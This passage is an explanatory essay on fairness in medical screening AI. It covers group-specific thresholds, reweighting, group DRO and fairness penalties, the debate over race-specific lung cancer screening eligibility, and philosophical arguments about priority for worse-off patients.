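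Screening needs an extra safeguard against lowering any group's sensitivity. The census system started from its most accurate decisions, so lowering the rate for men would not have improved accuracy. Screening programmes set their thresholds far below the most accurate one, accepting many false alarms to avoid a miss. If the invented programme chose the most accurate system with at least 80% sensitivity in each group, sensitivity would rise from 70% to 80% for poorer people but fall from 90% to 80% for better-off people. To prevent this, the programme could set the minimum at 90% or add a rule that no group's sensitivity may fall.

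### Where group-specific thresholds fail

A hospital can apply group-specific thresholds only if it knows each patient's group. If income is not in the record, the hospital could use type of insurance or postcode instead, but this would misclassify some patients. If the substitute correctly identified only three-quarters of the poorer people with cancer as poorer, levelling up would find about 12 extra cancers instead of 16. Thresholds based on race raise separate objections, most prominently in the debate over eligibility for lung screening.

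Sensitivity is also hard to estimate in small groups. The programme has only 80 poorer people with cancer. If 72 of them score above the new threshold, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 95%. A combined group, such as poorer women over 70, might include eight people with cancer. Each of them would change the measured sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points, so a threshold set using this group could give a very different sensitivity in later patients.

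Some threshold will reach the target sensitivity for any group, whatever the shape of its ROC curve. Equalised odds is harder to achieve because it also requires equal false alarm rates, so the groups' curves must share a point. In the invented programme, poorer people have a higher false alarm rate than better-off people at both sensitivities. If two curves meet only at their ends, where the system flags nobody or everybody, no useful pair of thresholds can satisfy equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random for the group with the better curve, to worsen its results to match the other group's. After levelling up, this would raise the false alarm rate for better-off people from 10% to 15%, adding 784 false alarms without finding any more cancers.

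Developers can also choose a shared threshold with the worst-served group in mind, so the hospital does not need to know anyone's group. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, did this for rare findings on chest X-rays. They started with a trained model whose thresholds balanced sensitivity against positive predictive value. Without changing the model's scores, they chose a new threshold for each rare finding that gave the worst-served group the highest possible sensitivity, provided that at least 5% of the alerts were correct.

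| Collection | Thresholds | Rare findings missed | Alerts per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | Original | 47% | 4.9 |
| Vietnamese | At least 5% of alerts correct | 27% | 38.9 |
| Vietnamese | At least 10% of alerts correct | 31% | 18.2 |
| Boston | Original | 87% | 6.4 |
| Boston | At least 5% of alerts correct | 74% | 19.3 |
| Boston | At least 10% of alerts correct | 81% | 7.1 |

In Boston, the miss rate for rare findings in the worst-served insurance group fell from 90% to 82% with the 5% requirement, which is a real improvement but still a poor result. Misses and alerts also don't change in proportion. In the Vietnamese collection, the stricter 10% requirement halved the number of alerts and raised the miss rate by only about four points, although the test images contained just 56 rare findings.

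### Changing what training rewards

Thresholds cannot improve a system's ranking of patients. For that, developers have to retrain it.

Developers can use reweighting to make up for a group's small share of the training data. In the invented programme, they would count each poorer patient four times as heavily, giving the two groups equal influence. With resampling, they would instead show the network the scans of poorer patients four times as often. Developers need to know every training patient's group to use either method, but the finished system needs only the scan.

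Oversampling shows a model the same scans repeatedly, which adds no new information. In *Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT*, Parikh and Feragen (2026) had 889 CT scans, including 91 from men with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer, but only 18 from women with it. They included scans from these women in nearly every training batch and trained the network to discard information about sex. They scored the model from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Averaged over all diagnoses and five validation runs, the score was 0.69 for women and 0.68 for men, but it was higher for women in three runs and for men in two, with differences of up to 0.14. The average score for squamous cell carcinoma was only 0.37, and they concluded that even aggressive oversampling could not fully make up for having so few women with the disease.

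Balancing the training data may not close a gap. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* examines systems that learn what healthy scans look like and flag scans that differ. These systems worked significantly better for men even when men and women supplied equal numbers of training images. When the data were balanced by race, performance did not differ significantly between racial groups.

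Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on whichever group is doing worst. It is a form of minimax training, because it minimises a maximum:

minimise the largest of (loss in group 1, loss in group 2, …, loss in group K)

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. At each step, the procedure calculates the loss for every group, gives more weight to groups with high losses, and adjusts the network. If another group then has the highest loss, the weight shifts to it.

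The definition of loss determines which group counts as worst-off. In the invented programme, better-off people have the higher overall error rate, so group DRO based on all errors would focus on them. To reduce missed cancers among poorer people, developers would have to calculate the loss only for people with cancer, which leaves 80 people in the poorer group. When disease is inherently harder to see in one group, the method may also reduce accuracy for everyone else without improving results for that group.

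Pham and colleagues found that group DRO, compared with ordinary training, cut the share of rare findings missed from 67% to 54% in the Vietnamese collection but raised it from 86% to 89% in the much larger Boston collection.

### Penalties for unequal error rates

Developers can also add a penalty for inequality to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference in error rates between groups

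Developers choose λ, which sets how strongly training penalises the gap in sensitivity between patient groups. If λ is zero, training ignores the gap, but if it is very large, training may close the gap by making the model useless for everyone.

That danger has appeared in experiments. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested penalties and several other corrections on networks that had to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. The existing corrections narrowed the gap between men and women but lowered accuracy for both. All but one also lowered sensitivity. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, in which the disadvantaged group loses nothing.

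Zietlow and colleagues blame the size of modern networks. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its training error is close to zero for every group and the penalty has almost no difference to correct. The gap appears only on new images. Corrections that rely on training error can still narrow it by making the network worse in general. Medical systems use similar networks, so the warning is relevant to them, but we can't tell from photographs of faces how often the problem occurs in medicine.

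Newer penalties have done better on medical images. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, considered age, race and sex together. At each training step, their procedure finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score. It adds a penalty if low-scoring sick patients in that group rank below high-scoring healthy patients from any group. A matching penalty applies to the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score. The researchers measured the remaining inequality as follows:

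disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity / highest sensitivity + lowest false alarm rate / highest false alarm rate)

On 82,282 chest X-rays, the new penalty reduced the average disparity from 0.254 to 0.127, while the AUROC fell by only 0.007 from 0.749. Group DRO reduced the disparity to 0.163 and removing demographic information reduced it to 0.154, both with slightly larger losses in AUROC. The standard errors for those two methods were about 0.05, so it is uncertain whether the new penalty reduces disparity more than they do.

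The disparity measure can also improve through levelling down. For the invented programme, it falls from 0.36 at the shared threshold to 0.17 with levelling up or 0.25 with levelling down, even though levelling down means the system misses 64 more cancers. Kurian and colleagues' ratios therefore do not show how much the worst-served groups gained or how much the best-served groups lost. Every patient in their X-ray data had at least one of the three conditions the model was meant to detect, whereas nearly everyone in a screening programme is healthy.

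The largest improvement comes from Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026). They used a model that matches images to written diagnoses. For each training image, they calculated how much more closely the model matched it to the correct diagnosis than to the closest wrong one, and treated this margin as the model's certainty. They then penalised differences between groups in the distribution of certainty. Comparing whole distributions matters because two groups can have the same average certainty while one has many more borderline cases.

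| Task | Groups compared | Sensitivity gap before | Sensitivity gap after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Six combinations of age and sex | 50 points | 26 points | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Glaucoma | Eight combinations of age, sex and race | 41 points | 31 points | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The skin results are good evidence that the gap can shrink without making the ranking worse. The finished model also works without demographic information about the patient. But the remaining gaps of 26 and 31 points are larger than the 20-point gap in the invented programme. The glaucoma researchers also had to put all non-White patients in one category to keep the groups large enough, so their results would not show a gap between Black and Asian patients, for example.

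How much a fairness correction lowers performance can vary with the disease. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* reports that the same approach narrowed gaps between combined groups in two tasks. The AUROC fell for COVID-19 detection but stayed about the same for detecting abnormalities on chest X-rays.

### Removing or adding demographic information

A network that can recognise a patient's race or sex may use it as a shortcut in place of signs of disease. In a 2024 study, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues trained models on X-rays from Boston to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that the models best at predicting patients' demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This correlation fits the shortcut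 explanation but does not prove it.

To remove the information, developers usually attach a second classifier that is trained to predict an attribute such as sex from the network's internal summary of the image. They reverse the second classifier's training signal before it reaches the main network, which then learns to detect disease while producing summaries from which sex is hard to predict. Developers need to know the sex of the training patients, but the hospital does not need to enter it for new ones.

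The MIT team tried both this method and training that concentrates on the worst-served group. Both reduced the gaps on new X-rays from the same hospital without a large loss of overall performance. When the team tested the corrected models on five collections from other hospitals, overall accuracy remained high, but some models again had large gaps between groups. Models without demographic information did slightly better than the others.

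This matters because hospitals often buy software that a company developed on other hospitals' patients. Corrections and thresholds fit the scanners, diseases and mix of patients in the training data, and any of these may differ elsewhere. If a new scanner lowered the scores of poorer patients, for example, a threshold that used to give them 90% sensitivity would give them less.

Removing demographic information can also discard information that helps diagnosis. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, point out that skin type changes how a lesion looks, and that doctors take such facts into account. In their system, a small additional network receives the patient's age, sex and other details and slightly adjusts the main network before it processes the image. On one set of skin images, sensitivity was 4.1% higher than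 with the best competing method, and under-represented groups gained more. The hospital must supply these details, although the system has a way of handling missing ones.

In *Positive-Sum Fairness*, Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of adding and removing racial information. They trained models on 237,972 chest X-rays at Lunit, which develops software for reading medical images. For lung lesions, giving the model the patient's race improved the AUROC for every racial group but widened the gap between groups. Removing racial information narrowed the gap but lowered the AUROC for at least one group.

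Belhadj and colleagues argue that the wider gap is acceptable here. Under their principle of positive-sum fairness, a new model may increase inequality if it improves overall performance and makes no group worse off than under the old model. This rules out levelling down, but they acknowledge that the principle depends on the model chosen for comparison and may favour large groups, whose gains raise overall performance the most.

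Whether levelling up passes the test also depends on how performance is measured. In the invented programme, it passes on sensitivity, which falls for no group, but fails on accuracy, which drops from 94.5% to 85.1% for poorer people. AUROC, the measure Belhadj and colleagues used, does not change when the operators move a threshold.

### Collecting more data

Zietlow and colleagues recommend that developers measure each group's error on patients outside the training set, collect more cases from the group with the highest error, retrain the model and repeat. Unlike reweighting, this gives the network new examples to learn from.

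When real images were not available, the researchers made artificial ones by blending similar photographs. In their largest experiment, they divided the photographs into four groups, by sex and by whether the person had the attribute in question. Adding artificial images for the weakest group raised its accuracy from 62% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In another experiment, however, artificial images improved accuracy for the worse-served sex but lowered sensitivity, which in cancer screening would mean more missed cancers.

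Real data are expensive to collect when a disease is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 500 more cancers among poorer people would mean screening 25,000 poorer people, which is more than the number of people in the entire invented programme. Developers can reduce the cost by collecting scans from patients who already have a diagnosis, but these patients may have larger tumours than those that screening is meant to find. More data will not help much if the scans are too blurred to show small tumours, and may reinforce a bias if doctors failed to diagnose some of the patients.

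### When is the trade-off real?

With a finished model, finding more cancers in a group almost always means more false alarms in that group. How many of these extra false alarms a better model could prevent depends on what causes them.

In the invented programme, levelling up lowers overall accuracy from 90.9% to 89.0%. About half of that loss would occur even if the system ranked poorer people as well as it ranks better-off people. Giving poorer people the same sensitivity and 10% false alarm rate as better-off people would add 196 false alarms and lower accuracy to 90.0%. The other half comes from the system's worse ranking of poorer people, which raises their false alarm rate to 15%.

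A model that ranked both groups equally well would therefore avoid 196 of the 392 extra false alarms. To keep accuracy from falling at all, it would have to find 90% of the cancers in poorer people with a false alarm rate of about 5%, which is better than the present system performs for better-off people. The skin results suggest that large improvements in ranking are sometimes possible. They are least likely where the scans contain too little information to tell sick people from healthy ones.

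Limited capacity can create a trade-off between the groups that changing the thresholds cannot remove. If the clinics can follow up only 2,108 people, adding 408 poorer people means turning away 408 better-off people. Raising the threshold for better-off people to the levelling-down point would remove 1,240 of them from follow-up, including 64 with cancer. Turning away 408 of those 1,240 at random would miss about 21 cancers, more than the 16 gained among poorer people. Turning away the 408 with the lowest scores would miss fewer cancers. With enough extra appointments, the programme could find the 16 cancers without missing any that it finds now.

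Better models take time to build, but a hospital can change a threshold in the meantime. If a better model becomes available, the hospital can set new thresholds and spare many healthy poorer people a false alarm. Until then, each extra cancer found among poorer people will come with about 25 false alarms.

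## Should lung cancer screening use different thresholds for different groups?

The United States applies the same eligibility rule to everyone when deciding who is screened for lung cancer, and researchers disagree about whether a fairer rule would set different thresholds for different racial groups.

### Who qualifies for screening

The US Preventive Services Task Force, or USPSTF, is an expert panel whose grades determine which preventive services most American insurers must cover. It recommends a low-dose CT scan every year for people who meet three conditions:

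- They are 50 to 80 years old.
- They have smoked at least 20 pack-years. One pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for a year.
- They still smoke, or they quit within the past 15 years.

Someone who smoked 40 cigarettes a day for 10 years has 20 pack-years and can qualify for screening, while someone who smoked 10 a day for 38 years has 19 and can't. This difference affects racial groups unequally. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups in Lung Cancer* (Young, Katki and colleagues, 2025) reports that among people aged 50 to 80 in a 2015 national survey who still smoked, 60% of Black people and 34% of White people had fewer than 20 pack-years.

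The task force's first rule, from 2013, set the starting age at 55 and required 30 pack-years. In 2021 it lowered both limits for everyone, partly to reduce racial disparities. Young and colleagues note that their group's earlier modelling found no reduction in the absolute gaps in deaths prevented or life gained.

The 2021 rule was still in effect in late 2026. Noguchi (2026) reported in *Advocates fight for expanded lung cancer screening guidelines* that advocates were campaigning in October to add risks such as family history and radon. In November, the task force met to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025, but lung cancer was not one of its three topics, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026).

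A screening programme could instead use a risk model to choose whom to screen. PLCOm2012 and LCRAT (the Lung Cancer Risk Assessment Tool) estimate a person's chance of developing lung cancer over the next few years, based on factors including age, education, smoking, lung disease, family history and, in the standard versions, race. The programme would then screen everyone above a threshold, such as 2%. A third model, LYFS-CT, estimates how much longer a person would live if they had three yearly scans. The American College of Chest Physicians recommends screening people who would gain at least 16.2 days of life. The task force declined to recommend risk models in 2021, citing too little evidence that they improve outcomes.

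### The case for group-specific thresholds

The main evidence comes from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited patients, many with low incomes, at community health centres in 12 southern states. Manful, Mercaldo, Blume and Aldrich (2026), in *Addressing algorithmic bias in lung cancer screening eligibility*, analysed 52,667 participants who had smoked, of whom 65% were Black and 31% White. Over 15 years, 1,689 developed lung cancer. If lung cancer was equally common in each group, about 1,100 of these cases were in Black participants, far more than the 28 cancer scans available to Gaur and colleagues.

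At this stage, sensitivity is the share of future lung cancer patients who are eligible for screening under the rule. A false alarm is an eligible person who doesn't develop lung cancer. Cancers missed by the rule add to those missed by the scan. If the rule admits half of a group's future cancer patients and the software finds 90% of their cancers, the programme can find at most 45% of the group's cancers. Incomplete attendance lowers that figure further. Span (2026) reports in *Years After He Quit Smoking, a Lung Cancer Scan Saved His Life* that only about a quarter of eligible Americans were up to date with screening in 2024.

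Blume, Aldrich and their co-authors tested eight existing strategies, including the task force's rule, PLCOm2012 and LCRAT. For most of them, sensitivity was 46% to 73% for Black participants and 72% to 80% for White participants. The gap remained when the researchers removed race from a model, dropped the limit on years since quitting, or applied one risk threshold to everyone.

They then designed two strategies with thresholds that differed by race, one adapted from the task force's rule and the other from PLCOm2012. Sensitivity was 71% to 73% for Black participants and 72% to 74% for White participants. False alarm rates were similar too, at 49% to 50% for Black participants and 50% to 53% for White participants. This is close to equalised odds. But sensitivity for White participants was near the bottom of its earlier range. Compared with a strategy that had reached 80% for them, the gap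 closed partly through levelling down.

In an earlier study of the same cohort, *Evaluation of USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines Among African American Adult Smokers* (2019), Aldrich, Mercaldo and colleagues used a simple race-specific rule to narrow the gap under the 2013 rule. Their rule required 20 pack-years for Black smokers and 30 for White smokers.

### One threshold and a different model

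Conahan, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, tried to equalise sensitivity with a single threshold. They used data from the PLCO trial, an American study of screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer. They trained their model on 33,403 Black and White participants who had smoked and tested it on another 34,209. Their method, GIFT, has two steps:

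1. Weight the training participants so that, statistically, cancer is unrelated to race.
2. Choose one threshold that gives about the same specificity as the task force's rule.

Only 4% of the training participants developed cancer, so the researchers combined GIFT with a classifier that learns from many smaller samples with a higher proportion of cancer cases. The model estimates risk from nine features, which do not include race.

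In the test data, sensitivity was 85%, compared with 78% under the task force's rule, and specificity was about 57% for both. The gap in sensitivity between Black and White participants fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.3. However, the task force's rule had missed cancers more often in White participants. From these figures, sensitivity appears to have risen from about 78% to 85% for White participants and changed little from about 84% for Black participants. This is levelling up, but for the opposite group from the one in the southern study.

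The 0.3-point gap is weak evidence that GIFT removes bias, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points in one direction to 7 points in the other. The interval is wide because Black people made up only about 6% of the training participants and had roughly 85 of the cancers. Reweighting may also have contributed little to narrowing the gap. During training, the gap was 2.8 points without it and 1.4 with it, and either figure could be due to chance. The method assumes that Black and White smokers have the same rate of lung cancer. The rates were close in this trial, at 4.4% and 4.1%, but Conahan and colleagues acknowledge that other research has found significant differences.

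### The case against

Coots and colleagues argue that different thresholds can harm people in every group. They applied LCRAT to participants in the National Lung Screening Trial, the American trial that also supplied the scans for Venkadesh21 and Sybil. The table shows the results of a shared 2% threshold and the thresholds that would make the miss rate about 15% in every group.

| Group | People with a risk above 2% | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold that misses about 15% |
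|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.3% |

They argue that when there are enough scanners for everyone, the threshold should sit where the expected benefit of screening equals its expected harm, so that screening goes only to people it should benefit on average. If that point is a 2% risk, equalising the miss rates would mean screening Hispanic people with a risk of 1.5%, who should expect a net loss, and turning away Black people with a risk of 2.2%, who should expect a net gain.

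The size of these losses follows from the 49-to-1 ratio of benefit to harm that a 2% threshold implies. For a person with risk r, measured in units of the harm of one needless screening:

net benefit = 49 × r − (1 − r) = 50r − 1

Screening 100 Hispanic people with a risk of 1.1% would do as much net harm as 45 needless screenings. Turning away 100 Black people with a risk of 2.2% would lose a benefit equal in size to the harm of 10 needless screenings. The objection to using different thresholds is therefore much stronger for people far below the threshold than for those just above it. In return for these harms, the programme would miss 15% of cancers in Hispanic people instead of 44%.

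The figures for Hispanic and Asian people are probably imprecise. In Gaur and colleagues' sample from the same trial, only about 4% of the scans came from people who were neither White nor Black.

### Why the two sides find different groups worst served

Most strategies in the southern study missed more cancers in Black people than in White people, but in the analysis by Coots and colleagues, Black people had the lowest miss rate of any group. One reason for the difference is that the trial admitted only people with at least 30 pack-years. Among people aged 50 to 80 who still smoked in the 2015 survey, 46% of White people but only 21% of Black people had smoked that much. A Black patient who develops cancer after 18 pack-years counts as a missed case in the southern study but could not have joined the trial. Everyone in the trial already met the task force's current age and pack-year requirements,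 so the trial cannot be used to identify cancers those requirements miss.

The same rule can produce different results in different populations. The 2021 rule had higher sensitivity for Black participants in the PLCO trial. But in the Multiethnic Cohort Study, the ratio of screening eligibility to lung cancer incidence was 53% lower for African American participants than for White participants, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Risk-Based Lung Cancer Screening May Reduce Racial, Ethnic Disparities*.

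The type of rule also affects which groups benefit most. Young and colleagues applied the 2021 rule and LYFS-CT to the same national sample, which represents 44 million people who had smoked. For each group, they estimated the life-years each rule would save as a share of the total that screening could save. The 2021 rule did best for White people, at 65%, and worst for Hispanic people, at 37%. LYFS-CT with its recommended threshold did best for Black people, at 60%, compared with 54% for White people. The 2021 rule relies on pack-years, which understate the risk of people who smoke lightly for decades, while LYFS-CT includes race and how long a person has smoked.

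The most important difference between groups is in calibration, or how closely the number of predicted cancers matches the number that occur. In *Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models*, Feng, Guida and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 641,830 Americans who had smoked, including 39,872 Black participants. For Black participants, 11 of the models predicted fewer than 75 cancers for every 100 that occurred. Fifteen of the models were also worse at ranking Black participants by risk than White participants.

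Suppose a model predicts 75 cancers for every 100 that occur among Black people, at every level of risk. A Black person with a predicted risk of 1.5% then has a true risk of 2%, and under a shared threshold of 2% she would not qualify for screening until her true risk reached about 2.7%. If benefit equals harm at a true risk of 2%, her threshold on the model's scale should be 1.5%. The principle that Coots and colleagues defend would then support a lower threshold for Black people, although equalising misses in their trial data would raise it to 2.3%.

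### What each argument has to assume

The case against different thresholds depends on three premises: the risk estimates are accurate in every group, screening has the same benefits and harms for people at the same risk, and the threshold is the risk at which the benefits equal the harms. Feng and colleagues' results are evidence against the first premise for Black Americans.

The third is also uncertain. Researchers often choose a threshold to match the size of the existing programme. Feng and colleagues, for example, set each model's threshold to select the same 38% of participants as the task force's rule. A threshold chosen this way doesn't show where benefit equals harm. If the true break-even point were 1%, screening would help anyone with a risk of 1.1%, whether or not they were Hispanic. The break-even point also depends on medical practice. According to AuntMinnie's *USPSTF's new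 lung cancer screening guidance lowers starting age*, the task force says that the benefit of screening depends partly on doctors resolving most false positives with further scans instead of invasive procedures.

There are two possible arguments for group-specific thresholds. The first is that the model's risk scores are too low for some group, so a lower threshold for that group corrects the error, as recalibrating the model would. The second is that equal sensitivity matters in itself, even if every score is accurate. This argument needs much stronger justification, because it means treating people with the same risk differently.

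The table gives Young and colleagues' results for LYFS-CT with a shared threshold, followed by the thresholds needed to save 65% of the available life in every group.

| Group | Life saved at a shared threshold of 16.2 days | Threshold needed to save 65% | People screened per 10 years of life gained at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 26% | 6.5 days | 285 |
| Asian | 35% | 7.3 days | 259 |
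| White | 54% | 12.6 days | 148 |
| Black | 60% | 13.8 days | 138 |

A Hispanic person who stood to gain 10 days would qualify, but a Black person with the same expected gain would not. Young and colleagues conclude that no guideline can both equalise sensitivity and treat people with the same expected benefit alike, because expected benefit is distributed differently in each group. They want guideline committees to state which aim they put first. Blume and Aldrich, who co-authored the paper, therefore accept that race-specific thresholds treat some people with the same expected benefit differently.

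The argument for a lower threshold is therefore strongest for Black Americans, because models underestimate their risk and both sides have a reason to correct for that. For Hispanic and Asian Americans, the argument depends mainly on valuing equal sensitivity for its own sake, and there is less data. Feng and colleagues had 9,781 Hispanic and 6,390 Asian participants, compared with 585,787 White participants.

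### Should race be in the calculation at all?

Critics of race-based medicine object both to group thresholds and to any model that includes race. Coots and colleagues describe the objection that using race suggests it is a biological category, which may stigmatise patients and lead to inappropriate treatment. Young and colleagues agree that race is a social construct. They think including it improves predictions because it stands in for conditions missing from the models, such as housing and access to care. If Black people and White people have different thresholds, it is also unclear which threshold applies to people of mixed race.

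Leaving race out of a risk model sometimes has little effect. Coots and colleagues found that diabetes models with and without race gave 94% of people the same recommendation, and that including race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. Most people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where screening makes little difference on average. But in lung screening, removing race did not close the gap in the southern study, and Young and colleagues cite evidence that removing it makes predictions less accurate for minority groups. Feng and colleagues favour keeping race in the models, according to HealthDay's *Risk-Based Strategies Superior to USPSTF Criteria for Lung Cancer Screening*.

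Counting years of smoking instead of pack-years is the simplest alternative, and it doesn't penalise people who smoke few cigarettes a day. HealthDay's *30-Year Smoking Duration-Based Criteria Could Increase Lung Cancer Screening* reports a study in which requiring 30 years of smoking raised sensitivity in every racial group but lowered specificity. In the same study, an updated version of PLCOm2012 improved both sensitivity and specificity at a matched overall eligibility of 27.5%. In the southern study, smoking duration also made sensitivity more equal, but the false alarm rate was 71% for Black participants and 61% for White participants, compared with about 50% for both under race-specific thresholds.

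Dropping the limit on years since quitting seems to widen the gap in eligibility between Black and White people. When the American Cancer Society did this in its 2023 guideline, the gap grew to 12 percentage points, according to *ACS 2023 lung cancer screening widened Black-White disparity*. This is probably because White people had more to gain from the change. In Young and colleagues' survey data, 61% of White people who had quit had done so at least 20 years earlier, compared with 54% of Black people.

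Another approach keeps race in the model but removes its effect on life expectancy. LYFS-CT estimates that Black people gain fewer days of life from screening, partly because their average life expectancy is shorter. In *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023) tested a "counterfactual" method that recalculates eligibility using the risk of death from any cause that a person would have if they were White. AuntMinnie's *Thoughtful data use should go into lung cancer screening eligibility* reports that this increased eligibility among African Americans by 13% without reducing it for Hispanic or Asian Americans. When the researchers also changed race in calculating the risk of dying of lung cancer, no additional African Americans qualified, because the model then gave them a lower cancer risk.

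Social measures might eventually make race unnecessary, but the best evidence comes from other diseases. Coots and colleagues describe PREVENT, a set of equations for heart disease risk that replaces race with an index of deprivation in the patient's postcode area. Its developers report that it is suitably calibrated for Black patients. Under PREVENT, about 17 million fewer American adults would be eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and Black adults would lose eligibility more often than White adults. This may not harm them, since the older equations overestimated risk in every racial group. For kidney disease, researchers replaced race with a blood test for the protein cystatin C, and the new estimates were about equally well calibrated for Black patients and others. A lung cancer model would need similarly informative measurements of the factors that race now stands in for.

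Politics may also limit the use of race. AcademyHealth, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that some task force members said federal health officials had removed references to race and ethnicity from the cervical cancer recommendation considered in November 2026. When members asked whether the text could go back for public comment, they were told the changes were only editorial.

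## When is lower overall accuracy justified?

A screening programme can do more good even though its overall accuracy falls, or less good even though its accuracy barely changes. These cases raise different moral questions because only the second takes away someone's chance of having a cancer found.

### When only the accuracy figure falls

Levelling up lowers the invented programme's accuracy from 90.9% to 89.0%, because it adds 392 false alarms and finds only 16 more cancers. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed cancer is instead as bad as 49 false alarms, the ratio behind a 2% threshold, finding those 16 cancers makes up for 784 false alarms, twice as many as levelling up adds.

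The false alarms still harm healthy poorer people. If finding one cancer were worth 9 false alarms, the 16 cancers would be worth only 144, and levelling up would do poorer people more harm than good. The break-even ratio is 24.5 false alarms to one cancer. Above that ratio, total benefit alone is enough to justify levelling up, without a theory of justice, as long as the clinics can offer 408 more appointments.

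### When total benefit falls

Now suppose the clinics cannot follow up more than the current 2,108 people. The operators can still equalise sensitivity by lowering the threshold for poorer people and raising it for better-off people until the system finds 85% of the cancers in each group.

| | Shared threshold | Equal sensitivity, same capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, better-off (of 320) | 288 (90%) | 272 (85%) |
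| Cancers found, poorer (of 80) | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) |
| Cancers found, total | 344 | 340 |
| False alarms, better-off | 1,568 | 1,274 |
| False alarms, poorer | 196 | 490 |
| False alarms, total | 1,764 | 1,764 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.90% | 90.88% |

(The split of the false alarms assumes that each group's ROC curve runs straight between the two points given earlier.)

Better-off people lose 310 appointments that had found 16 cancers, and poorer people gain 306 that find 12. Total detections fall by 4 because the system ranks poorer people less accurately, so the average appointment finds fewer cancers among them.

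Overall accuracy barely shows this. It drops by 0.02 percentage points, about a hundredth of the drop from levelling up, even though the programme now finds fewer cancers. Accuracy within each group is misleading, because it rises from 90% to about 92% for better-off people, who lose detections, and falls from 94.5% to about 87% for poorer people, who gain them.

### Reasons to accept the loss

Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could have special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, but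 Nagel thinks it more urgent to help the disabled child, though he allows that other considerations could outweigh this. By similar reasoning, finding 12 cancers among poorer people could matter more than finding 16 among better-off people, if each of the 12 counted for over a third more than each of the 16.

But poorer patients may not be worse off in the way that matters here. Someone with an undetected lung tumour is in grave danger at any income, so the 16 better-off people who would lose out are unlike Nagel's healthy child. Defenders of priority can answer that "worse off" should refer to a person's whole life, and that poorer people have on average had worse health and have less to fall back on. The groups do differ in this way on average, but the better-off group will include some people whose lives have gone badly in other ways.

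Giving priority to the worse off is also easy to confuse with preferring a larger benefit. In Parfit's examples, each unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it. If a missed cancer harms a poorer person more because she is less likely to come back for another scan, then finding her cancer is a larger benefit, and preferring it requires no special concern for the worse off.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that giving priority to the worse off without limit can favour small benefits for people who are already well off over large benefits for people who are better off still. He instead bases priority on compassion, which is owed only to people who are badly off. This objection barely weakens the case for priority in cancer screening, because anyone with untreated lung cancer is badly off enough to deserve compassion.

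The argument from equal claims does not depend on who is worse off. Parfit suggests that if officials unequally divide publicly owned goods that they could easily have divided equally, others may rightly suspect favouritism, so one might hold that unequal shares need a moral reason. The complaint is about getting less than someone else. In the talk *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), Temkin imagines giving Andrea one piece of candy and Rebecca two, and Andrea immediately protests that this is unfair. Similarly, a poorer person who helps pay for a public screening programme could ask why it has a 70% chance of finding her cancer and a 90% chance of finding her neighbour's.

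The best answer to her is that finding four more cancers is a moral reason to prefer higher overall accuracy. If equal claims mean only that every cancer counts once, whoever has it, then finding 344 cancers is better than finding 340. She would reply by comparing people one at a time. A poorer person with cancer stands to gain 15 percentage points of sensitivity, and a better-off person with cancer stands to lose 5. The better-off group loses more in total only because it has four times as many people with cancer. Philosophers disagree about whether many small claims can outweigh fewer large ones. Here the total loss is small and the difference between individual claims is large, which favours the poorer patient.

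Parfit also notes a limit to the argument. If equal shares matter only because they prevent favouritism, then officials who honestly tried to divide the goods equally and failed by accident have no reason to correct the result. A developer could defend an unintended sensitivity gap in the same way. This defence no longer holds once the hospital has measured the gap, because leaving the thresholds unchanged is then a decision.

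A third argument is that a public programme should not add to the disadvantages poorer patients already have, such as later diagnosis and worse treatment. Whether the invented programme does so depends on the comparison, because poorer people do slightly better than they did with radiologists alone, but the gap between the groups has doubled.

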